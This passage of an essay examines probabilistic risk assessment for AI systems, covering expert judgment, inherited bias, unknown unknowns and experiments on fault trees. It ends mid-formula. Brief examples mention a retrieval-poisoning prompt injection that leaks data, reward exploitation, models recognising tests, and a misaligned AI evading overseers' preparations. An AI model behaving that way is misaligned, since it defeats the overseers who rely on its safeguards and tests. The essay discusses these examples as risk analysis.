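# Expert judgment, inherited bias and unknown unknowns in the probabilistic risk assessment of AI systems

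## How a probabilistic risk assessment of an AI system is made

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how much harm a complex system could cause. Assessors list the ways the system could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The method became prominent in the Apollo space program, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted it in the 1970s. Several research groups now want to apply it to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as large language models and the software agents built on them.

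Probabilistic risk assessment gives a nuclear regulator an estimate of the danger to compare with a limit, and a written record of the reasoning behind it. People who apply the method to AI hope for the same. Reactor analysts can look up how often a pump fails, but nobody has a comparable record for AI, so experts supply most of the figures from judgment, and any flaws in their judgment carry over into the result. The result also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to write down.

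### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the analysis of risk to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Every answer fills one row of a table, and for them the risk simply is the table, which they write as a set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Here s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do. A more familiar formula multiplies probability by damage, which Kaplan and Garrick think is misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives the same product as one certain death, but few people would treat the two as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

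They also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. Their example is the ocean, which is a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than to a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The distinction matters for AI because much testing assesses only the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly score what a model can do, and that a capability score doesn't include the likelihood or amount of harm. To get from the score to a risk, somebody has to write a scenario, a chain of events leading from the hazard to a harm, and put numbers on its steps. The scenarios, their steps and the numbers together make up the risk model.

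Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief, as distinct from frequency, which is counted over repeated trials. They use a lottery to set the scale. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing 632 or lower in a blindfolded draw from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Under this definition, assessors can put a number on an event that has never happened. When critics object that the data are too thin, Kaplan and Garrick reply that probability is meant for exactly that situation. The reply is fair, but it also means that the number can be no better than the belief it expresses.

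### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor analysts build scenarios with two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward in time. According to the NRC's *Event tree*, it starts with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails, until every branch ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, which analysts join with logical connectors such as AND and OR.

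This example combines the two, using invented numbers. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. The backup fails only if both pumps fail (an AND), so if they fail independently, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose both draw water through the same valve, which sticks one time in a thousand. The backup now also fails if the valve sticks (an OR), which raises the chance to about 1 in 900, nearly all of it due to the valve. If the cooling pipe breaks once in a thousand years, the sequence "pipe breaks, backup fails" should occur about once in 900,000 years. Analysts repeat this for every sequence that leads to the same outcome and add up the results, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes.

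According to the NRC's *Fault tree*, analysts develop a fault tree by splitting a system until they reach parts or operator actions for which failure-rate data exist. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a massive growth in data on components and human reliability since the early reactor studies.

Risk estimates become less certain as they move from the machinery to its effects on people. According to the NRC, estimates of how often a reactor core is damaged have fairly small uncertainties. Estimates of how much radioactive material then escapes are less precise, and estimates of the resulting illness and economic loss are the least certain, since they depend on things like the wind. Much of what worries people about AI is its effects on society, which are similarly far removed from the system itself.

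### From a list of aspects to a report card

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment describe in detail how to apply the method to AI systems. A spreadsheet workbook, still in an early test version, guides assessors through their framework. Assessors first record which system and version they are assessing, how much access they have to it, and what period their estimates will cover, such as one year or five.

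The assessors then look for hazards. A reactor analyst can study the plans of the plant, but for AI systems Wisakanto and colleagues supply a taxonomy of "aspects" instead. It has four categories: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biochemistry; affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access; and impact domains, the parts of life where the harm would occur. Assessors consider one aspect at a time. They hold the rest of the system fixed, imagine that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from dangerous abilities as well as from failures at useful tasks. In the workbook's examples, one system's reasoning yields an effective new scam, and another's faulty understanding of cause and effect leads to disastrous decisions in the running of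 a nuclear plant.

The individual hazards in the taxonomy are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. Wisakanto and colleagues think a mediocre answer to the right question is more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they chose breadth over depth.

For each hazard, the assessors then write out a risk pathway, the causal chain at the core of a scenario. They can work forward from the system or backward from the harm, much as with event trees and fault trees. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system looks up documents in a database before it answers questions. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system takes in the document, retrieves it later during a routine query, and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The harm is a breach of confidentiality, and assessors can ask for evidence for each link that leads to it.

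Assessors assign the end of the pathway one of six severity levels. Level 1 begins at one death or $10 million of damage, level 3 at 700 deaths or $7 billion, and level 6 at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion, with parallel scales for unemployment, war, the environment and social disorder. Assessors then place the likelihood in one of nine bands, numbered 0 to 8. Band 8 covers anything more likely than 1 in 10, band 7 covers 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the lower bands continue down by factors of ten. The bottom band, for the practically impossible, covers only odds of one in a trillion or less, so odds of one in a billion have no band. The bands are wide because Wisakanto and colleagues regard an exact probability for an unprecedented event as false precision.

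One person can do all this, but a team is strongly recommended. Members first estimate separately. Where their figures differ widely, they compare their assumptions and revise. This procedure is adapted from the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, then revise in rounds after seeing the others' anonymous estimates and reasons. Team members don't have to agree. If a gap remains, the team keeps the highest well-reasoned estimate to avoid understating the risk, but this rule itself pushes the result upward.

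Finally, a fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the workbook produces a report card. The card shows the highest level within each group of aspects, the highest level overall, and a breakdown by kinds of societal damage, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Reactor analysts add their sequences together, but the overall level on the report card is that of the highest-rated scenario, however many moderate ones there are. A separate grid counts the scenarios at every combination of severity and likelihood, and Wisakanto and colleagues want readers to consult this grid and the log of reasons alongside the card.

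### One scenario with numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and assessors worry that it could plan an attack that shuts down a regional power grid for weeks. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest splitting such a scenario into conditional steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessors settle on three probabilities for the coming year, invented here for illustration: 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0025, or 1 in 400, which falls in likelihood band 6. If the blackout would kill at least 700 people, its severity is level 3, and the table gives a risk level of 5.

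Of the three figures, the 0.5 is the closest to being measurable. The developer can test the model, and if it plans such an attack in a realistic simulation, the figure rises to 1. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence, and lowering the figure takes judgment, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues expect this to be the normal case.

The 0.1 depends on who would want to do this within the year and whether they could get hold of the model and bypass its safeguards. Testing can inform parts of this estimate. If testers can bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts, to take an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors may use that figure as partial evidence. But they have to rely on judgment to estimate the intentions of people who have not yet acted.

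The 0.05 is also mostly judgment. It depends on how fast engineers could repair the grid and how long hospitals could run on generators. Past blackouts provide some evidence, but storms, rather than an adversary, caused many of them.

If the true chance of misuse is 0.01, the product drops to 1 in 4,000 and the risk level to 4. Because the bands are wide, a tenfold error in one step changes the risk level by only one. However, errors multiply along the chain. Suppose the assessors put both of the judged steps too low by a factor of three, an error that hardly anyone would notice in either figure alone. The true product is then nine times larger, about 1 in 44, and the risk level is 6. Independent errors would sometimes cancel, but this cannot happen when every step is wrong in the same direction.

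### Why AI leaves more to judgment

In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) lists the sources analysts use for their numbers: statistics from the system itself, such as flight data in civil aviation, data on similar equipment elsewhere, tests, models, and expert opinion. She calls expert opinion "both essential and controversial" and would confine it to the parts of a problem that the experts really know. An AI assessor can in principle use all of these sources, but will exhaust the ones other than expert opinion sooner than assessors in other fields do.

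Like AI systems, the first commercial nuclear reactors were new and had few accidents from which to estimate risk. Paté-Cornell recounts that analysts drew on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines, which worked because the parts were similar. It is much less clear that experience with last year's AI model applies to next year's, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that past failures may be a poor guide when capabilities advance this fast.

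AI models also lack the kind of components that established methods of risk analysis rely on. These methods assume, according to *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026), that component failures propagate and produce system-level effects. Engineers design a reactor component by component, whereas AI developers run an optimization procedure that fits billions or trillions of variables to data. Touzet and colleagues stress that this leaves developers without a complete blueprint of the model's internal logic. They cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science, which likens these models more to growing brains than to airplanes or power plants. A fault tree for such a system has no natural stopping point. Assessors can split the grid scenario into steps, but the steps are events in the world, and nobody keeps a table of their failure rates.

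The system also changes as developers retrain it and release new versions, and as users connect it to new tools. Unlike a valve, an AI system may meet its objective in ways its designers never foresaw, including by getting around the safety system. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Evidence about the system goes out of date, so someone has to judge how much of it still applies.

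### What goes wrong in judgment, and what never reaches it

Research on judgment has named the errors that matter most here. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number or example already seen. Availability is the tendency to think an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Overconfidence here means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for what one knows. Motivational bias is the tendency to shift an estimate, knowingly or not, toward the answer that suits the person giving it.

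The framework is exposed to all of these errors of judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the workbook's categories and examples and so overlook more unusual risks. They also insist that assessors have no incentives tied to the outcome. An error of judgment that enters the risk model this way is called an inherited bias, meaning a systematic error in an assessment that comes from the judgments fed into it.

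There are other dangers that assessors never judge. Wisakanto and colleagues sort them in a matrix by whether assessors are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand it** | Known known: a model exploits its reward function in a way that tests reproduce | Unknown known: an edge case that existing theory covers but no current test checks |
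| **Do not understand it** | Known unknown: a jump in capability that people expect without knowing what form it will take | Unknown unknown: a failure from a combination of factors that nobody foresaw |

For known knowns, assessors can often take their numbers from data. For known unknowns, they have to supply the numbers themselves, so inherited bias affects these numbers most. Unknown knowns and unknown unknowns get no number, because nobody has listed them as risks. By working through the taxonomy systematically, assessors may find an unknown known that a colleague in another field could have told them about. For unknown unknowns, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend exploring failure modes, repeating the assessment, and leaving an ample buffer in the estimate, though they give no formula for its size.

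They acknowledge both weaknesses, writing that the framework depends heavily on expert judgment and "inherits associated biases and limitations", and that, like all current methods, it "cannot guarantee safety or completely address unknown unknowns". They still believe that a reasoned estimate to the nearest order of magnitude is more useful to a decision-maker than an unexamined intuition. Whether it is depends on how much error the experts introduce into the risk model and how much of the danger comes from hazards that aren't on the list.

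## Why no list of risks can be shown to be complete

Risk analysts call an assessment complete if it includes every scenario that matters. Nobody can check this directly, because that would mean comparing the assessment with scenarios nobody has thought of. Assessors can still try to estimate how much risk the missing scenarios add. Statisticians and philosophers worked on that problem long before it came up for AI, and some of their methods work under conditions that AI assessors can rarely meet.

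### The probability of "something else"

The probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to one. Suppose assessors list four ways an AI system could cause a disaster this year and give each a probability of 1%. The remaining 96% covers both the case where no disaster happens and the case where one happens in a way they didn't list. Assessors who report a total risk of 4% have therefore given every unlisted disaster a probability of zero, whether they meant to or not.

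An obvious way to fix an incomplete list is to add an entry for "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. A doctor uses one when she allows that a patient's symptoms may have a cause she hasn't considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the discovery of a new disease as an example. The disease moves out of the catch-all and becomes a hypothesis of its own, leaving a smaller catch-all.

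A catch-all entry for unlisted risks needs a probability. In a discussion published in 1962, part of which appears in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed reserving a probability ε for hypotheses nobody had suggested and proceeding as usual with the remaining 1 − ε. His colleague George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1. He added that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians usually use ε for quantities too small to matter.

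Lindley's proposal preserves comparisons. If assessors think misuse is twice as likely as an accident, that ratio stays the same whatever ε is, because the same factor of 1 − ε scales both probabilities. They can use the ratio to decide which of two safeguards to build first. But to decide whether to release the system at all, they need the total risk, which depends on ε.

The philosopher Abner Shimony, who introduced the catch-all in 1970, recommended not assigning it a numerical probability. In his account, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* summarizes it, people reason over the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed and add new ones as they are proposed. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, agree that the catch-all should have no numerical probability. An ordinary hypothesis has a theory behind it, which people can compare with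 rival theories to judge how plausible it is, and use to work out how likely each observation would be. The catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above", so it provides neither a starting probability nor any predictions. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, requires both.

In one example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 1 in 3,000 if it is careless, so if she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now consider a careless kitchen more than three million times as likely as a careful one. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five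 positives certain. The evidence for a careless kitchen had seemed overwhelming only because she had compared it with a careful kitchen and no other explanation.

The inspector had a warning because five positives were very unlikely under either of her original hypotheses, but a risk assessor gets no such warning about a disaster that hasn't happened.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the history of science gives us reason to make the catch-all large. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) calls our inability to consider all serious alternatives to a hypothesis the most significant challenge to scientific realism, which is roughly the view that our best theories are true. He has documented cases, including nineteenth-century research on heredity, in which scientists believed they had eliminated every plausible rival to a theory, but later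 scientists preferred a rival the earlier ones had never considered.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* restates this argument in probabilities. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all should get about as much probability as the best theory. Evidence can eliminate the listed rivals but can't count against a theory nobody has formulated, so the best theory's probability can never rise above about one half.

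The same paper contains an objection to Stanford. His cases show that people fail to notice plausible alternatives when these exist, but not that any exist in a given field today. A field might even gather evidence that none do, for instance if its theories survived generations of serious attempts to replace them. The objection seems right, but AI risk assessment is far too young to have such a record.

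Stanford's argument also needs adjusting before it applies to risks. Theories of the same thing compete, so an unconceived rival takes probability away from the best one. Because hazards mostly don't compete, an unlisted route to disaster adds to the total risk and leaves the estimates for the listed routes roughly unchanged. The limit of one half therefore has no counterpart in a risk model. Stanford's historical cases are still relevant as examples of experts who were wrongly sure they had thought of everything.

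### "Other" as one more scenario

The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government study of reactor accidents published in 1975, drew the same complaint. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it, the critics were worried about the scenarios the study's authors hadn't thought of, not the ones they had included. Because the full list is infinite, no amount of careful work would satisfy these critics.

Kaplan and Garrick concede that every list of risks is incomplete, but they reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks incompleteness alone is enough reason not to build, but the gaps can differ in size. A country choosing between a new type of reactor and a coal plant knows far more about how coal plants fail.

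They then add a last row to their table of scenarios for everything not otherwise listed, which makes the list logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick, but they think it turns an emotional question into one about probability. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about that probability, which is that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet. They can use Bayes' theorem to estimate a limit on how often such an event occurs from the number of years without one, and they can pool the years from all similar plants.

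Suppose similar reactors have run for a total of 3,000 years without an unlisted kind of accident. If such accidents happened once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of 3,000 years without one would be about 5%. An analyst who started by treating all frequencies as equally likely would now be 95% confident that the frequency is below once in 1,000 years. In general, the 95% upper limit on the yearly frequency is about 3 divided by the number of accident-free years.

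An accident-free record can put a useful upper limit on the accident rate when the record is long, the plants are alike, and nobody could have overlooked an accident. Even then it can't show that the rate is very low, since a limit of one in a million per year would take three million years of operation without an accident. Six months of use without a disaster gives an AI model a limit of six disasters a year, which is useless. Pooling the records of several models would help if the new one resembled the old ones, but developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

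The evidence itself is also flawed. Kaplan and Garrick say that if an "other" scenario had occurred, analysts would already have moved it to the list. But then the "other" row is always empty, and analysts can report that nothing unlisted has ever happened, however many surprises their industry has had. A fairer count would include every accident that was missing from the list when it occurred. Analysts also need a damage estimate for this row, and years without unlisted accidents provide no evidence of how bad one would be.

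### Estimating unseen kinds from rare ones

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. To compute this Good-Turing estimate, they divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Alan Turing devised the method for codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a developer has logged 200 failures of an AI system and sorted them by kind, and 12 of them are the only failure of their kind. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. To see why, imagine shuffling the 200 failures into a random order and looking at the last one. It is new if its kind doesn't appear among the other 199, which is true of 12 of the 200. If failures keep coming from the same source, number 201 should be new about as often as number 200.

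This is a justified number for "something else", and the developer can calculate it without knowing what the unseen kinds are. But it depends on failures still coming from the same source. Suppose the 200 failures came from a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and the developer now lets it issue refunds. It couldn't lose the company money through mistaken refunds before, so the log contains no such failures and the 6% doesn't cover them. Retraining the model can have the same effect, as can users finding a new purpose for it.

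The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A misspelled name and a leaked customer database each count as one failure. A catastrophic kind of failure that makes up one in 10,000 would hardly affect the 6%, and would probably not appear among 200 observations. The figure depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures, since splitting a category tends to create more kinds with a single case.

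Assessors have almost no catastrophic failures to count. They could instead estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between experts' lists, as ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two samples. But experts who have read the same papers will tend to miss the same hazards, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

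Where there are too few accidents to count, assessors have to argue that the danger is small, and they can make mistakes in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the probability in a risk report holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

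The report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In the example, this is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

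A model can be flawed because it omits something. In 1954 American weapon designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, using a model that left out the contribution of lithium-7. The test yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers made this omission even though they were serious people working in a hard science and knew what was at stake.

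Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. They cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. None of these figures measures how often risk assessments are wrong. The 11% also consisted largely of rounding and transcription errors, which often don't change a paper's conclusion.

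Particle physics offers a more direct example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year, reasoning that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without visible disasters. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw that the experts had missed. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Correcting for this, they found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

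Ord and colleagues argue that the extra uncertainty in the formula is more likely to raise a very small risk estimate than to lower it. When a report's figure is one in a billion, there is hardly any room below it, so almost any other value will be higher. One objection to the formula is that no argument is ever certain, so assessors could never finish. Independent arguments help, because all of them would have to fail together. A safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider gave three successive arguments that any black holes it produced would be harmless, with the later ones covering the case in which the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own reasoning may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

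The weakest part of the calculation is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the experts are wrong in some unspecified way. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to give it, and it brings back the problem of the catch-all. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment at roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and treats that chance as most of the upper limit on the total risk. The true risk would equal that limit only if any flaw in the safety argument meant certain destruction, and a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger.

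The correction currently matters less for AI than for colliders, because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it, "very far from tiny". The estimate of 1 in 400 for the power-grid scenario barely changes if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. If those figures are 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, the estimate rises to about 1 in 140, which is still in the same likelihood band. The correction would become important if a developer claimed that the risk from its model was one in a billion.

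### What people can conclude about what they haven't conceived

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among possibilities people have already thought of, and it has no step for adding a new one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a step, called "reverse Bayesianism". When people become aware of a new possibility, they lower the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion to make room for it, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the next serious AI incident will be due to misuse and a 40% chance that it will be due to an accident. She then learns of another cause and gives it 10%. The rule lowers misuse to 54% and accident to 36%, but it does not determine the 10%.

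The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the old ratios too. Once the food inspector suspects that her strips don't work, for example, her five positives are weak evidence about the kitchen, and her view of whether the kitchen is careful should move back toward where it started. The ratio is still three million to one if the strips work, but she no longer has much reason to assume they do. Similarly, assessors who learn that an AI model can recognize a test have to reconsider every estimate that relied on its good behavior in tests, but their estimate of how likely thieves are to steal the model may stay the same.

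Karni and Vierø later extended their theory from possibilities people have just discovered to the suspicion that there are things they haven't thought of. In this version, a person's choices reveal how strong the suspicion is and how much she dislikes the prospect. A new discovery may strengthen the suspicion, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The theory describes how someone can act consistently on such a suspicion, but it doesn't determine how strong the suspicion should be.

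Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), come closer to answering that question. They observe that people seem to learn which situations are more likely to bring surprises. Someone who moves to an unfamiliar country can reasonably expect more surprises than someone who stays at home, without being able to name any of them. By the same reasoning, assessors can expect more surprises from a new class of AI system than from a minor update, and prefer decisions they can reverse. This reasoning supports the ample buffer that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't settle how large the buffer should be either.

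### Dark speculation

Assessors can try to imagine more risks instead of estimating how many remain unimagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure and a mathematical model for doing so. It divides catastrophic events into those already observed, those that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those nobody has imagined, which it labels *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). The model assumes that people record whatever they imagine and never forget it, so events can move only toward the observed group.

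The procedure copies an exercise from US terrorism insurance. A government program sends insurers a detailed description of a fictional attack and asks what it would cost them. One description has a car bomb spreading radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write AI catastrophes in similar detail. Underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks, would then estimate how often each event would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish it, and start on another scenario.

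Carpenter and colleagues call the running total the process-knowable risk estimate. Leaving aside gradual losses, which the procedure does not update, it is:

expected yearly loss = Σ(λ × ξ) over observed events + Σ(λ × ξ) over imagined events

Here λ is the estimated number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each. An analyst who relies on history may pick up only a fraction π of the imagined risk by casual thought. For each imagined risk, that analyst's estimate is (1 − π) × λ × ξ lower than one that counts the risk in full.

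Suppose past AI incidents cost $20 million each and happen once every two years, for an average of $10 million a year. The agency has also described a $5 billion catastrophe, which the underwriters expect once a century, adding $50 million a year. The process-knowable risk estimate is the sum, $60 million a year. An analyst who includes only a fifth of the imagined risk adds $10 million instead of $50 million and arrives at $20 million a year, which is $40 million less.

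Carpenter and colleagues call this difference the analyst's bias, but they measure it against their own estimate, not the true value. Suppose the underwriters overestimated the catastrophe's frequency and it really happens once in a thousand years. It then adds only $5 million a year, the true total for the two risks is $15 million, and the analyst who hardly speculated is closer to it. The model largely excludes this outcome by assuming that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. If the underwriters all erred in the same direction, the total would inherit their bias. Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. That is plausible for finding hazards, but for estimating the total it depends on how good the numbers are.

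Carpenter and colleagues also consider overestimation, which they call hyperanxiety. A frightening scenario might lead a regulator to ban or delay a system that is actually safe enough. Their remedy is to separate the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who estimate the probabilities. The writers can then invent freely, and the underwriters, who have no stake in the story, can give it a probability close to zero. In the model, this works if the underwriters' skepticism lowers the estimate by more than the scenario raises it. Whether real underwriters are that skeptical about a vivid story needs testing, and Carpenter and colleagues report no trial. They suggest carrying out the procedure as the best way to find out whether it has any value.

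It still makes sense to separate thinking up scenarios from rating their likelihood. In Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook, one person can do both, and people may be reluctant to give a low rating to a scenario they have spent a day developing.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The writers may favor dramatic events, or ones that resemble events they already know, and so leave the same gaps as everyone else. The model treats catastrophes as independent, but a newly discovered exploit could set off a series of attacks, and a damaged power grid could bring down financial markets. Malicious people could learn from the published scenarios. A misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might also avoid whatever its overseers have prepared for and do something they haven't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that some scenarios should stay secret,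 but secrecy makes it harder for others to check and improve them.

Speculating about risks can also make people overconfident. The total leaves out events nobody imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may underestimate the remaining risk, while one who has never speculated might assume it is very large. In experiments, people also tend to underestimate a branch labeled "all other problems", so a long, detailed list may increase their overconfidence.

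The agency also has to decide when to stop commissioning scenarios. In the model, it should continue as long as the expected benefit of another scenario exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But that benefit depends heavily on how bad the next unimagined catastrophe is likely to be. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the agency has stable expectations about this, and concede that the assumption may easily fail. To apply the stopping rule, the agency would need to estimate the severity of events that its scenarios leave out.

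## Experiments on judging likelihoods and noticing omissions

Psychologists have tested how well people allow for what a list leaves out. One of the earliest experiments, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), used a fault tree and asked people to judge the reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), their review of this and related work, gives the figures for each group.

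### The car that won't start

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, and divided the delays among the branches. One group saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

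Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems". When the tree omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches, that figure should have risen to 46.8%, because "all other problems" then included the omitted causes, but it rose only to 14%.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share due to "all other problems" | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
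| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the omitted branches' share to the branches that remained. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely. This result is more worrying for risk assessment, because the omission lowers the estimated total as well as distorting how people divide it.

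The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics gave "all other problems" about half the share it should have had, while students with the same tree gave it less than a third. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject still did not adjust fully but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

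The "due" figures come from other people's answers to the full tree, and nobody checked them against repair records. So the experiment shows that people given different lists contradict one another, but not who is right about cars. The removed branches were also ordinary faults that a driver would recognize at once if somebody mentioned them. In Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, they were unknown knowns. An experiment of this kind can test only for those, because the experimenters have to know what they removed.

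The researchers also redrew the tree without removing anything. Adding detail under a branch made little difference, but when they split a branch in two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems.

### Why people miss what isn't listed

People may give too little to "all other problems" for at least three reasons. They may not think of the missing causes. They may think of one but file it under one of the remaining branches, because the categories are ambiguous. Or they may trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it included anything important. Trusting the tree would be fairly sensible, and if it explained the result, we would learn much less from the experiment about people's judgment.

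Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed people listing causes to see what came to mind, and sorting causes into categories to see how much ambiguity mattered. Participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but credibility explained none of the underestimation. Availability was a broad cause, and ambiguity contributed where the designers couldn't remove it.

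This suggests that warning readers that an AI risk assessment's list is incomplete won't help much, because they still have to think of what is missing. The participants in the car experiment had such a warning. Ambiguity about categories is probably worse for AI than for cars. If an attacker tricks an AI agent into leaking customer records, one assessor will file this under misuse and another under agent failure, and each may assume that the category they are looking at covers most of the danger.

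### Support theory

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects, called support theory. In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Support theory assumes that people judge descriptions instead. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is:

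s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

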